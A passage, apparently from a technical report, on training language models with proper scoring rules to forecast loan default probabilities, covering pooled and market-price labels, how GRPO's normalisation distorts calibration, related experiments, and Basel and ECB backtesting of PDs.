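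The other drawback is that the model cannot learn differences within a pool. For the pool of 2% and 6% borrowers described earlier, whose label is 4%, a model that correctly reports 2% and 6% loses 0.0004 per loan, while a model that reports 4% for everyone gets a perfect score. When the models are scored against individual outcomes, the correct model does better by 0.0004 per loan on average. The same test as before could detect this advantage with about 2,350 loans, so a lender with tens of thousands of such loans would lose a detectable difference by pooling them.

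Imperfect pools do much less harm in a test than in a reward, where they change what the model learns. Lai and colleagues find that if the true PDs within a bucket differ somewhat, the confidence intervals for comparing forecasters are still valid but wider than necessary.

Experiments outside lending suggest that a model learns moderately faster without the noise. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trained models to identify an animal by asking questions. One version was rewarded for the information a question gained in the game actually played, and the other for the average gain over all possible answers. Rewarding the average gain raised the share of games solved from 34.0% to 43.3%. It also helped with plants and countries, but for celebrities it lowered the share from 23.3% to 17.3%. *RLiD* (2026) found that removing the noise of individual realizations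 consistently improved the direction of training updates. The learning gain was too small to distinguish from zero in its main comparison, and about 7% in a noisier variant. Neither experiment involved events as rare as defaults, where single outcomes are much noisier.

### Single outcomes and the model's reasoning

The closest test of a pooled label for a forecasting model comes from American football. Singh and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model estimate the probability, at a given point in a game, that the team with the ball would win. As in default forecasting, the correct answer is a probability, but the record contains only one outcome. Betting markets quote odds throughout the game, which provide an independent benchmark.

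Singh and colleagues describe two problems with using the Brier score against the game's result as the reward. The first is the noise already described. The second is that reinforcement learning normally adjusts the probability of the whole text, including the reasoning the model writes before its answer. If an underdog wins, training reinforces whatever argument led the model to give it a high probability, however poor the argument was. They found that this made the model's reasoning incoherent.

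A survey by Xu and colleagues describes a related problem, which they call outcome-rationalizing reasoning. It suggests that gradients from a known result may train a model to give explanations that fit the result instead of the evidence available at the time. In lending, a model trained this way might learn to describe the accounts of any company that survived favorably. Its stated reasons would then be a poor basis for explaining a loan refusal, even if its PDs were acceptable.

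Singh and colleagues changed the label to an empirical win rate, which is how often teams in a similar state of play had won in the past. They also kept the training from altering the model's written reasoning, either by having the model answer without any or by applying a gradient mask. With the mask, the model still reasons before answering, but the training update applies only to the final forecast.

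The model trained this way to answer directly was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a much larger model used without special training. The forecast still followed from the model's reasoning after training with the mask, but not after ordinary training.

The trained model's accuracy was less impressive. It had the same Brier score as the larger model and a simple table of win rates. The betting market did slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information that the others lacked. The experiment shows that a language model can learn a table of past frequencies and report it with good calibration, but it gives no evidence that the model can be more accurate than the table. A lender that already has a statistical scoring model would need a language model to be more accurate to justify its cost.

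Football also makes pooling unusually easy, because the score, the time left and the position of the ball describe much of a game's state, and the same states recur every season under nearly the same rules. Xu and colleagues note that grouping similar states still leaves sampling error in the win rate. They recommend comparing this kind of training, on the same data and computing budget, with a separate calibrator, a small model that corrects the forecasts afterwards. If the calibrator does as well, there is little reason to retrain the language model.

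The mask prevents the reward from damaging the reasoning, but also from directly improving it. A model that starts with a poor understanding of company accounts would have to learn to read them in some other way.

### Market prices as labels

A market price can replace the pooled rate when people trade on the event, as in Levy's training on Polymarket prices. Each model saw the question and a short news summary. The reward was the expected log score if the market's probability were correct, so a higher score means closer agreement with the market. Training raised the score from −1.66 to −0.42 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, from −0.98 to −0.31 for the 3-billion model and from −1.00 to −0.41 for the 7-billion model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62.

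Models of all three sizes stopped improving at about the same level. Levy concludes that the news summaries limited them. A better label cannot make up for wrong information in a summary. In one supporting example, the market put the chance that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by a certain date at about 0.6%, but the summary misstated what had happened, and the model answered 100%.

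Levy has since returned to training on real outcomes. In a 2026 essay, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, Levy writes that training on market prices is more stable but introduces limits and biases. Models trained on prices improved quickly on heavily traded questions but did poorly on others. Levy guesses that they learned to look for an existing forecast online instead of working one out, which fails when few people have written about the question. A larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, trained on outcomes with access to search tools and archived web pages, outscored much larger commercial models on 100 questions from a forecasting tournament.

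That success shows that single outcomes can work as labels, but not that they are better labels, because the model, the tools and the training method all changed too. Turtel and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion with their 14-billion-parameter model, whose calibration improved greatly after training on outcomes. They added synthetic questions to the training set and safeguards against unstable learning. In a simulation, betting on the model's forecasts returned more than 10%.

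Levy compares the noise to that of ordinary language-model training, where each next word is also a single draw from many possibilities. Models learn from such draws because there are very many of them and the updates shrink over time. The comparison is encouraging for a lender with millions of loans, but less so for one with a few hundred defaults.

Market prices are hard to beat as forecasts. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) trained several models to predict how prediction markets would resolve, and none matched the latest market price on the Brier or log score, although the test covered only 18 markets. But Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, documents two systematic biases in the prices of 23 million sports trades on Kalshi, a large US exchange for event contracts. A model trained on those prices would learn the biases too.

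A model trained only to match the market will also have trouble beating it. For this reason, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using prices alongside outcomes. One of its proposals keeps the outcome reward and adds a penalty for differing from the market's probability, which is weighted less in markets where few people trade. The outcome can then correct errors in the price, but it also brings back some of the noise.

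### What a pool would be for loans and returns

The obvious way to pool loans is by rating grade, the group to which a bank assigns borrowers of similar risk. Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 loans in each of ten grades. For a grade with a true PD of 1%, the observed default rate used as the label has a standard error of only 0.1 percentage points. But a model trained on these labels learns to reproduce the bank's rating system. It isn't rewarded for distinguishing riskier borrowers from safer ones within a grade, which is the main reason to have a language model read the loan file.

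Splitting the pools further soon leaves too few loans in each. With ten sectors and ten years as well as ten grades, each pool has 100 loans. If the true PD is 1%, about 37% of these pools have no defaults and receive a label of 0%, while about 26% have at least two and receive a label of 2% or more. Most of the outcome noise returns, and all 100 borrowers in a pool have the same error in their label.

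Splitting by year can also restore some of the outcome luck that pooling was meant to remove. If the 2009 default rate were used to label loans made in early 2007, the label would reflect a recession that the lender could not have known about. A loan label could instead use only years before the decision, just as the football labels came from past games. That would avoid hindsight, but the label would be slow to reflect a change in the economy. A reasonable compromise is to pool by grade over many years, split grades by sector only where there are enough defaults, and keep some weight on individual outcomes so that the model can still learn differences within a grade.

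The extra interest that investors demand on a large company's bonds, compared with government bonds, also implies a PD. This PD is usually higher than the rate at which such companies default, because investors also want compensation for bearing the risk. A lender would have to subtract that compensation before using the PD as a label, and any error in the subtraction would carry over into the label.

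Returns are harder to pool, because the average return is small compared with the noise. If yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20%, estimating their average with a standard error of one percentage point takes 400 independent years. Adding similar shares from the same year helps less than adding the same number of independent returns, since similar shares tend to rise and fall together. The spread of returns is much easier to estimate. If volatility is steady and daily returns are roughly normal and independent, one year of about 250 daily returns gives the yearly standard deviation to within about one percentage point.

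A pooled label for returns could be the distribution of past returns on shares with similar volatility, centered on a single long-run average for the whole market. A model trained on this label could learn how uncertain to be about each share, but not which shares will do better than others of similar volatility, because they would all have the same label.

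## Training a language model on the score

Most of the experiments below train the model with some version of GRPO. One step in standard GRPO's calculation stops honest forecasts from earning the most reward, even when the score is proper.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a lender trains a model on past loans. One update works like this:

1. The model reads a loan file as it stood on the day of the decision and writes several answers, each with its own reasoning and a PD at the end. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
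2. The training program reads the PD from each answer and scores it against what the borrower did.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model to make every word of an answer with a positive advantage likelier, and every word of an answer with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

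The program does this for a batch of borrowers at once, and the updated model then writes new answers. Training only selects among answers the model has already written, so if every answer about a borrower gives the same PD, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that loan.

Suppose the model writes four answers for a borrower with a true PD of 1%. The table shows their advantages under the Brier reward, in ten-thousandths.

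| Reported PD | Borrower repays | Borrower defaults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +1.6 | −148.4 | +0.125 |
| 1% | +0.9 | −49.1 | +0.375 |
| 1.5% | −0.4 | +49.6 | +0.125 |
| 2% | −2.1 | +147.9 | −0.625 |

Although each outcome favors a wrong forecast, the honest forecast of 1% has the largest advantage when averaged over 99 repayments for every default.

Subtracting the group average is harmless because it shifts the scores of all the answers about a borrower by the same amount. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the subtraction leaves the direction of the average update unchanged and only shrinks it, to 15/16 of its size in a group of 16.

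### Why dividing by the spread breaks the score

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This helps stabilize training by keeping updates similar in size from one question to the next. But the standard deviation depends on whether the borrower repaid. In the example it is about 0.00014 after a repayment and 0.011 after a default, so dividing by it reduces the weight of a default relative to a repayment by a factor of about 78.

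| Reported PD | Borrower repays | Borrower defaults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +1.14 | −1.34 | +1.12 |
| 1% | +0.62 | −0.44 | +0.61 |
| 1.5% | −0.26 | +0.45 | −0.26 |
| 2% | −1.50 | +1.34 | −1.47 |

The forecast of 0.5% now has the largest average advantage, although the true PD is still 1%.

Ye and colleagues give a general formula for this distortion. In a large group, training moves the forecasts as if the probability of each outcome had first been divided by the spread of the scores under that outcome, and the results then rescaled to add up to one. Leaving out a tiny constant that programs add to avoid dividing by zero, the effective odds of default are

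p/(1 − p) × (spread of scores after a repayment) / (spread of scores after a default),

where p is the true PD.

The next step is a derivation from this formula, not a result that Ye and colleagues report. Suppose the forecasts in a group all lie close to some value q, with a small standard deviation s. A small change in q changes the Brier score at a rate of 2q after a repayment and 2(1 − q) after a default. The two spreads are therefore about 2qs and 2(1 − q)s, and the formula becomes

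effective odds of default ≈ p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q).

The effective odds are the true odds times the odds that the model currently forecasts. This also holds for the log score and any other smooth, strictly proper score. The appendix to *Beyond Binary Rewards* shows that the two slopes of such a score are q and 1 − q, each multiplied by the same weight, so the weight cancels.

If the true PD is 1% and the model already forecasts 1%, the effective odds are 1/99 × 1/99, or 1 to 9,801, so training pulls the forecast towards about 0.01%. Once the forecast falls to 0.1%, the target is about 0.001%, and the pull continues until the forecast reaches the lowest number the model may report. Training also lowers a forecast that is already too low. For a borrower with a true PD of 2% and a forecast of 1%, the target is about 0.02%.

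When the model forecasts a 1% chance of default under the undivided Brier score, a default pushes the forecast up 99 times as hard as a repayment pushes it down, so the pushes cancel if there are 99 repayments for each default. After the division, the two outcomes push equally hard, so the forecast moves toward the more common one. The pushes then balance only when the true probability is 50%. Events less likely than that end up with the lowest permitted forecast, and more likely events with the highest.

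The derivation applies to forecasts that are already close together. When forecasts for one question are spread evenly over the whole range, the scores vary about equally under both outcomes, so the division causes little distortion. The distortion grows as the forecasts converge, as they are supposed to during training.

A pooled label avoids this particular problem. The spread then doesn't depend on a chance outcome, so the division changes only the size of each borrower's update.

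### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, drawing the true chance of a yes in each category at random between 0 and 1. They trained a very small model to pick one of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, for each category, with the log score as its reward.

With the division, the model ended up forecasting 1% for every category whose true rate was below 50% and 99% for every category above it, which matches the derivation. Its calibration error, the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies after sorting the forecasts into bins, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. The size of the error also fits the derivation, because the categories below 50% should have an average rate of about 25%, which is 24 points above the 1% forecast.

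The versions with and without the division were both right 75% of the time when the researchers counted only whether each forecast fell on the correct side of 50%. This measure would be useless in lending, where almost every PD is below 50%. The main harm there would be that every borrower got the same minimum PD, so the lender could no longer tell safe borrowers from risky ones.

Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on data from real gene experiments. Given the name of a gene and a group of other genes that tend to be active together, the model estimated the chance that suppressing the first gene would strongly affect the group. On genes held back from training, its calibration error was 0.292 when GRPO divided by the spread and 0.036 when it did not. PPO and RLOO, two other training methods that do not divide by the spread, had errors of 0.038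 and 0.040. In the simulation, the common practice of capping how far one update can change the model had almost no effect on calibration.

Ye and colleagues tested the division on a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. The model forecast Polymarket questions after searching a news archive limited to articles published before the forecast date. They trained it with the Brier score and with the log score, each with and without the division. They used Brier's original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2.

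| Training reward | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731 on the same questions, and giving equal probability to every answer scored 0.771. So training with the division made the model's score worse, leaving it close to the score for equal probabilities.

The comparison in the first row overstates the damage to the probabilities. The version with the division gave 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, compared with 3 for the other version. Each unusable answer received the worst possible score of 2, and together they account for about half of the gap. The log-score runs had similar numbers of unusable answers, 10 and 13, so nearly all of that gap comes from the forecasts. Ye and colleagues trace most of the harm to calibration, as the theory suggests. The forecasts became too extreme, but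 the models picked the right answer about as often as before.

### Prediction markets

A year earlier, Turtel and colleagues saw the same overconfidence while training their 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the standard GRPO forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. In one example, the model's reasoning described it as very unlikely that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, and its forecast was 0.000.

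Removing the division caused some answers to switch between English and Chinese mid-sentence and others to break down into gibberish. The researchers added penalties for foreign-language text, nonsense and missing explanations, which reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. Such penalties leave the score proper as long as they do not depend on the PD. With these penalties and another 100,000 computer-generated questions, 13.1% of forecasts fell in the extreme ranges.

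They also showed each question to the model only once, in date order. When they repeated questions, the model learned the answers instead of learning to forecast. This would seriously constrain a lender with few defaults, which would be tempted to train on the same loans many times. Bereket and Leskovec trained on their gene data 16 times without losing calibration on new genes, so repetition is not always harmful. But a loan file that includes the borrower's name and the date may be as easy to memorize as a news question.

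The table gives results for 1,265 later questions, on the usual Brier scale from 0 to 1. The best model combined seven forecasts for each question and used ReMax, which subtracts a learned baseline instead of the group average.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 14-billion model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
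| ReMax, seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The profit in the simulated betting came almost entirely from questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%. On those questions, the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were far from 50%, the model's bets did no better than chance. That is discouraging for lending, where most of the default probabilities that matter are close to zero.

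Training also raised the average log score of Ye and colleagues' best model, from 0.73 below the market's to 0.40 below. This model trained on forecasts from several dates before each event. They also gave different models the same articles, to measure how much of the improvement came from choosing better evidence and how much from using it better. With identical articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the original model's. The articles the trained model chose improved any given model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, which is also the main task when a lender has already assembled the loan file.

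### Five scores compared

To compare proper scores, Turtel and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. They used GRPO without the division and changed only the score. They tried the Brier, log and spherical scores and two members of the beta family, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8). The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²). The weights of Beta(2,8) center on cut-offs around 20%, and those of Beta(8,8) on 50%.

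The last column of the table is the AUC, the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Score used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
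| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Training on each of the five scores improved the model's forecasts. Since 28.5% of the test events happened, forecasting 28.5% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model beat that baseline by about 9%, and the model trained on the Brier score beat the same baseline by about 19%.

The differences among the top four are too small to guide a choice, because most of these results come from a single training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and log conditions three times, the order reversed, with the log-trained models averaging a Brier score of 0.1651 and the Brier-trained models 0.1662. The log score's advantage in calibration held up better, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066, although the worst log-trained run was no better calibrated than a typical Brier-trained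 one. Beta(8,8) was clearly worse calibrated than the others. Lenders have little reason to use it anyway, because it puts almost no weight on low probabilities.

Turtel and colleagues also estimated that, for every score, more than half of the improvement came from removing a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. A lender could correct much of this error by adjusting the forecasts afterwards, without retraining the language model. The rest of the improvement is harder to get without training. Training on the Brier score made the forecasts more informative about which events would happen, while training on the log score mainly made them less erratic.

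### Rewarding an answer and its confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* tests, on a 7-billion-parameter model, its combination of a correctness reward and a Brier score for the stated confidence. The researchers trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Following Turtel and colleagues, they left out the division by the spread.

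A model rewarded only for correct answers got 63.0% right, with a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the Brier term cut the calibration error to 0.03 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1%. On mathematics problems, the Brier term reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

The gain carried over only partly to other subjects. On six sets of questions unlike those used in training, the calibration error was 0.21, which is still large but much lower than the 0.46 of the model trained only to be correct and the 0.40 of the original model. A lender that trained a model on consumer loans and used it for small businesses might see a similar loss of calibration.

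The researchers also compared this method with a simpler approach, in which a second language model was trained only to judge whether the first one's answers were correct. The judge had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, so this approach got most of the benefit, but it did worse on the unfamiliar questions, with an error of 0.24. Having the model write about its uncertainty before stating a confidence also helped. Without that step, the HotpotQA error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but the answers were less than half as long.

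For loans, the correctness term adds little. If the model has to answer "repay" or "default", the better answer is "repay" for any borrower with a PD below 50%, so almost every answer would be the same. Only the Brier term would teach the model to distinguish a PD of 1% from one of 5%. The method may be more useful when a loan can end in several ways, such as late payment, restructuring or default. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several answers at once, each with its own confidence.

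### Language models tested on loans

The loan experiments address the more basic question of whether a language model can assess borrowers at all. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) gave loan data to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters without training them for the task. It compared them with LightGBM, a standard program that builds a forecast from many small decision trees.

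| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.61 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.67 |
| LightGBM | 0.73 |
| LightGBM and Gemma combined | 0.70 |

The language models ranked borrowers better than chance but worse than LightGBM, and combining Gemma with LightGBM did worse than LightGBM alone. That last result matters most for a lender, which would hope that a language model picks up information its existing system misses. However, these were small models reading the same structured data as LightGBM, so the comparison doesn't show how a much larger model would do with accounts, letters and other text that LightGBM can't easily use.

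Results also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model predicted the outcomes of loans from LendingClub, a US online lender. The first prompt asked it to act as a borrower with a given credit profile. The AUC was 50.5%, no better than guessing. The F1 score, which is high only when a model finds most of the cases it is looking for and raises few false alarms, was 4.7%. The model's forecasts of loan returns received a weight of only 1.7% in the best combination with other forecasts. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised the F1 score to 34.0%.

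Neither AUC nor F1 measures whether about 2% of borrowers with a stated PD of 2% default. Doubling every PD, for example, would leave the AUC unchanged. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined the calibration of models that had not been trained for the task, using 31 prediction datasets. Their probabilities were often too high or too low across the whole range. A lender can correct this kind of error relatively easily with a few hundred known outcomes, if defaults are not too rare.

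*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) used GRPO to train a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict loan approvals and explain them to the applicant. Approval is a different target from default, but the study indicates how long such training takes. After a stage of imitation on 30,000 cases, the main GRPO stage used 15,000 cases and took about 30 hours on two workstation graphics cards. At that rate, a million loans would take about 2,000 hours. A lender could manage that with more hardware, but could not easily repeat the training to compare several scores.

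### From news events to rare defaults

The training experiments on real questions all involved events much more common than default. In the comparison of five scores, about 1,900 of the training events happened. At a default rate of 1%, a lender would need about 190,000 loans to have as many defaults.

Bereket and Leskovec balanced their gene data so that half the cases were positive, although strong effects are rare. A lender could do the same to speed up training, but if 2% of its borrowers default, a model trained well on equal numbers of defaults and repayments will give the average borrower a PD of about 50%. The lender would then have to divide the forecast odds by 49, and that correction would be wrong if the true default rate changed.

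A calibration error of 0.03 or 0.04 is good for news events but too large when few borrowers default. In a portfolio where 1% of borrowers default, a model that gave everyone a PD of zero would have an error of only 0.01. A useful model for this portfolio would need to be far better calibrated than any of those trained on real questions, and the lender would need to measure its errors relative to the size of the PD.

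The limits on extreme forecasts are another obstacle. Bereket and Leskovec allowed nothing below 1%, and the comparison of five scores clipped forecasts at 0.1%. The Basel rules on bank capital let banks use PDs as low as 0.05% for companies. A model that couldn't go below 1% would overstate a 0.05% PD twentyfold.

Ye and colleagues' log reward treats the probability given to the actual outcome as at least 0.1%, but doesn't change the forecast itself. They show that this limit makes the score improper for rare events. A report of 0% gets a perfect score when the borrower repays, and the same penalty as a report of 0.1% when the borrower defaults. On average, a report of 0% therefore scores better than the honest one for every true PD up to about 0.27%, well above the limit. Clipping the reported PD before computing the score for either outcome avoids this problem, and the Brier score needs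 no limit.

But the Brier score makes unreadable answers a bigger problem. Turtel and colleagues gave such answers a reward of −1, the worst possible. In a group of 16 forecasts near 1%, one unreadable answer gives the other 15 an advantage of about 0.06 when the borrower repays. The differences between good and bad PDs in the first table are a few hundred times smaller. Until the model reliably uses the right format, these updates will mostly teach it formatting.

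## Testing default probabilities under bank capital rules

Bank supervisors were comparing stated PDs with actual defaults long before anyone trained a language model to state them. Their concern is capital, which is funding that can absorb losses because the bank doesn't have to repay it. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for capital requirements. Its internal ratings-based (IRB) approach lets a bank, with its supervisor's permission, calculate its requirement from its own PDs. Lower PDs reduce the requirement, so a bank can gain by understating them, and supervisors check that they are high enough.

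A lender might want to reuse these checks as a training reward because they are well established and already reduce a set of PDs and defaults to a single result.

### What the rules require

The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* requires a bank to sort its corporate borrowers into at least seven grades of rising risk, plus one for those in default. Each grade's one-year PD must be the long-run average of its yearly default rates. At least one data source must cover five years or more, and a bank with longer relevant records must use them. The data should include both good and bad years.

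Suppose a grade had default rates of 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.7%, 0.8% and 2.4% over five years, with the same number of borrowers each year. The average is 1.0%, although the rate was below 1.0% in four of the five years. Without the last year, the average would be 0.65%, so a short record with no recession in it can make a grade look much safer than it is.

The bank then adds a margin of conservatism, which must be larger where its data or methods are weaker. Under the version of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* chapter on risk components that takes effect in November 2028, the PD must also be at least 0.05% for companies and 0.1% for credit-card customers who carry a balance. Loans to governments have no minimum.

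A borrower counts as defaulted when a material payment is more than 90 days late, or when the bank considers the borrower unlikely to pay in full unless the bank takes steps such as selling collateral. The label therefore depends partly on judgement. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In the June 2026 edition of its guide to internal models, it expects banks to give staff clear guidelines for such judgements and to check regularly that different people label cases the same way (ECB, 2026). A lender that trains a model on defaults would need the same check, because a scoring rule treats an inconsistent label like any other outcome.

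At least once a year, the bank must compare each grade's default rate with its PD and show that the rate is within the expected range. If default rates stay above the PDs, the bank must raise the PDs, but the rule does not require it to lower them if default rates stay below.

A bank could use a language model under these rules. It may set a grade's PD by averaging a statistical model's PDs for the individual borrowers in that grade, provided that people oversee the model and consider relevant information it leaves out.

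### Tests that treat defaults as independent

The simplest check is the binomial test. Take a grade of 1,000 borrowers with a PD of 1%. If the PD is right and the borrowers default independently, the number of defaults follows a binomial distribution with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.1. The test finds the probability of at least as many defaults as the bank observed, and rejects the PD if that probability is below 5%. For a large grade, this is close to rejecting the PD when the default rate exceeds

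PD + 1.645 × √(PD(1 − PD)/n),

where n is the number of borrowers. Here the limit is 1.52%, so the PD passes with 15 defaults and fails with 16.

The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) use a similar test, the Jeffreys test. It starts from a standard prior for the true PD, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/2. If D of N borrowers default, the parameters become D + 1/2 and N − D + 1/2. The p-value is the probability, under this updated distribution, that the true PD is below the bank's PD. A small p-value means that the true PD is probably higher than the bank's.

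For the grade of 1,000 borrowers with a PD of 1%, the two tests give these results.

| Defaults | Binomial p-value | Jeffreys p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 48% |
| 15 | 8.2% | 6.3% |
| 16 | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.2% |

At the 5% level, both tests pass the PD with 15 defaults and reject it with 16. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) also reports identical results from the two tests on simulated portfolios, so the choice between them matters little.

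The ECB requires a Jeffreys test for every grade and another for the whole portfolio. The largest banks have had to report validation results for all their approved internal models since 2024 at the latest, according to the ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024). The test uses the final PD, including any floor and margin of conservatism. A pass therefore means that the PD with these additions is not clearly too low, but it is little evidence that the underlying forecast is accurate. Running many tests also produces failures by chance. If a bank had seven independent grades with exactly the right PDs, at least one would fail a 5% test in about 30% of years.

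The Hosmer–Lemeshow test combines all the grades into one result. For each grade it computes

(D − N × PD)² / (N × PD × (1 − PD)),

and adds up the results. If the PDs are right and the bank set them before seeing the outcomes, the total approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are grades. The squaring makes the test two-sided, so a PD that is too high counts against the bank as much as one that is too low.

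In the earlier example with two grades of 500 borrowers, grade A (PD 1%, 10 defaults) contributes 25/4.95, or 5.05, and grade B (PD 8%, 30 defaults) contributes 100/36.8, or 2.72. The total of 7.77 has a p-value of about 2%, so the PDs fail. Grade A also fails the Jeffreys test, with a p-value of about 2%, but grade B passes because its PD was too high. The whole portfolio passes too, because the bank expected 45 defaults and had 40.

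Spiegelhalter's test uses the Brier score and needs no grades, which suits a language model that states a different PD for every borrower. If a borrower's PD of p is right, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). For an outcome y of 1 or 0, the actual squared error differs from this by

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p).

The test adds up these differences and divides the total by the standard deviation it would have if every PD were right, which is the square root of the sum of (1 − 2p)² p(1 − p). A result above about 2 or below about −2 is evidence of poor calibration.

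For the two grades, the total is 5 × 0.98 − 10 × 0.84, or −3.5, and the standard deviation is 5.5. Their ratio is −0.63, so PDs that fail the Hosmer–Lemeshow test easily pass this one, because the errors in the two grades went in opposite directions and largely canceled out. The Brier score was 0.03825, which is better than the 0.04175 expected from correct PDs of 1% and 8%. A lender using Spiegelhalter's test on a language model should therefore also check the low and high PDs separately.

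### Defaults that move together

All four tests assume that borrowers default independently, but a recession hurts many of them at once. The standard way to describe this is the one-factor model. Each borrower has a creditworthiness for the year,

z = √ρ × y + √(1 − ρ) × u,

where y is the state of the economy, the same for everyone, and u is the borrower's own fortune. Both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The asset correlation ρ sets how much of the variation comes from the economy. A borrower defaults if z falls below a threshold chosen to make the average probability of default equal to the PD.

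Once y is known, the remaining luck is independent, and each borrower defaults with probability

Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ × y) / √(1 − ρ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. In a very large portfolio, the default rate is almost exactly this probability. For a correct PD of 1% and an asset correlation of 0.12, it varies as follows.

| Year | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Good year, 1 in 20 | 0.10% |
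| Median year | 0.66% |
| Bad year, 1 in 20 | 3.1% |
| Very bad year, 1 in 1,000 | 9.0% |

The average over all years is still 1%, but a few bad years account for much of it. The default rate is below 1% in about two years out of three.

To find how often the rate exceeds 1.6%, set the formula equal to 0.016 and solve for y. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.016) is −2.144, the economy has to be worse than

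(−2.326 + 0.938 × 2.144) / 0.346 = −0.91,

which happens in about 18% of years. In a grade of 1,000 borrowers, individual luck adds a little more variation, and 16 or more defaults occur in about 20% of years. The binomial and Jeffreys tests should reject a correct PD at most 5% of the time, but here they reject it about four times as often.

An asset correlation of 12% is within the 4% to 24% range that the capital rules use, although Casellina and colleagues cite research suggesting 5% to 10%. With a correlation of 5%, the default rate in a very large portfolio would still exceed 1.6% in about 15% of years.

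When defaults are correlated, the binomial test is more likely to reject a correct PD in a grade with more borrowers. The test's limit moves closer to the PD as the grade grows, because borrowers' individual luck averages out. The economy affects all the borrowers together, so its effect doesn't average out. Casellina and colleagues simulated grades with a correct PD of 0.5% and an asset correlation of 5%. The binomial test wrongly rejected 10.3% of the grades with 500 borrowers and 27.5% of those with 10,000. For a PD of 5%, the rates were 21.9% and 36.8%.

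A bank can raise the limit to allow for correlation, but the test then misses more real errors. With an asset correlation of 0.12, a very large portfolio with an estimated PD of 1% would fail only if its default rate exceeded 3.1%. If the true PD were 2%, the default rate would exceed that limit in only about 20% of years. One year of defaults is therefore weak evidence about a long-run PD, even when the bank has many loans.

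### Point-in-time and through-the-cycle PDs

A point-in-time PD is the best forecast for the coming year given current economic conditions. It rises before an expected recession and falls in a recovery. A through-the-cycle PD averages over good and bad years, so it changes mainly when the borrower's own position changes. In the one-factor example, the through-the-cycle PD is always 1%. A forecaster who knew in advance how the economy would turn out would report point-in-time PDs between 0.1% and 3.1% in nine years out of ten.

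A proper score rewards reporting the point-in-time PD. Under the Brier score, reporting 1% every year adds an average penalty of 0.00012 per loan compared with reporting each year's true probability. That is slightly more than the penalty for reporting 2% for a borrower whose PD is always 1%. No forecaster can predict the coming year's economy well enough to report the true probability, so the achievable gain is smaller. But default rates persist from year to year, with an average correlation of about 40% in Casellina and colleagues' data, and a model whose training examples include recent economic news would learn to use it.

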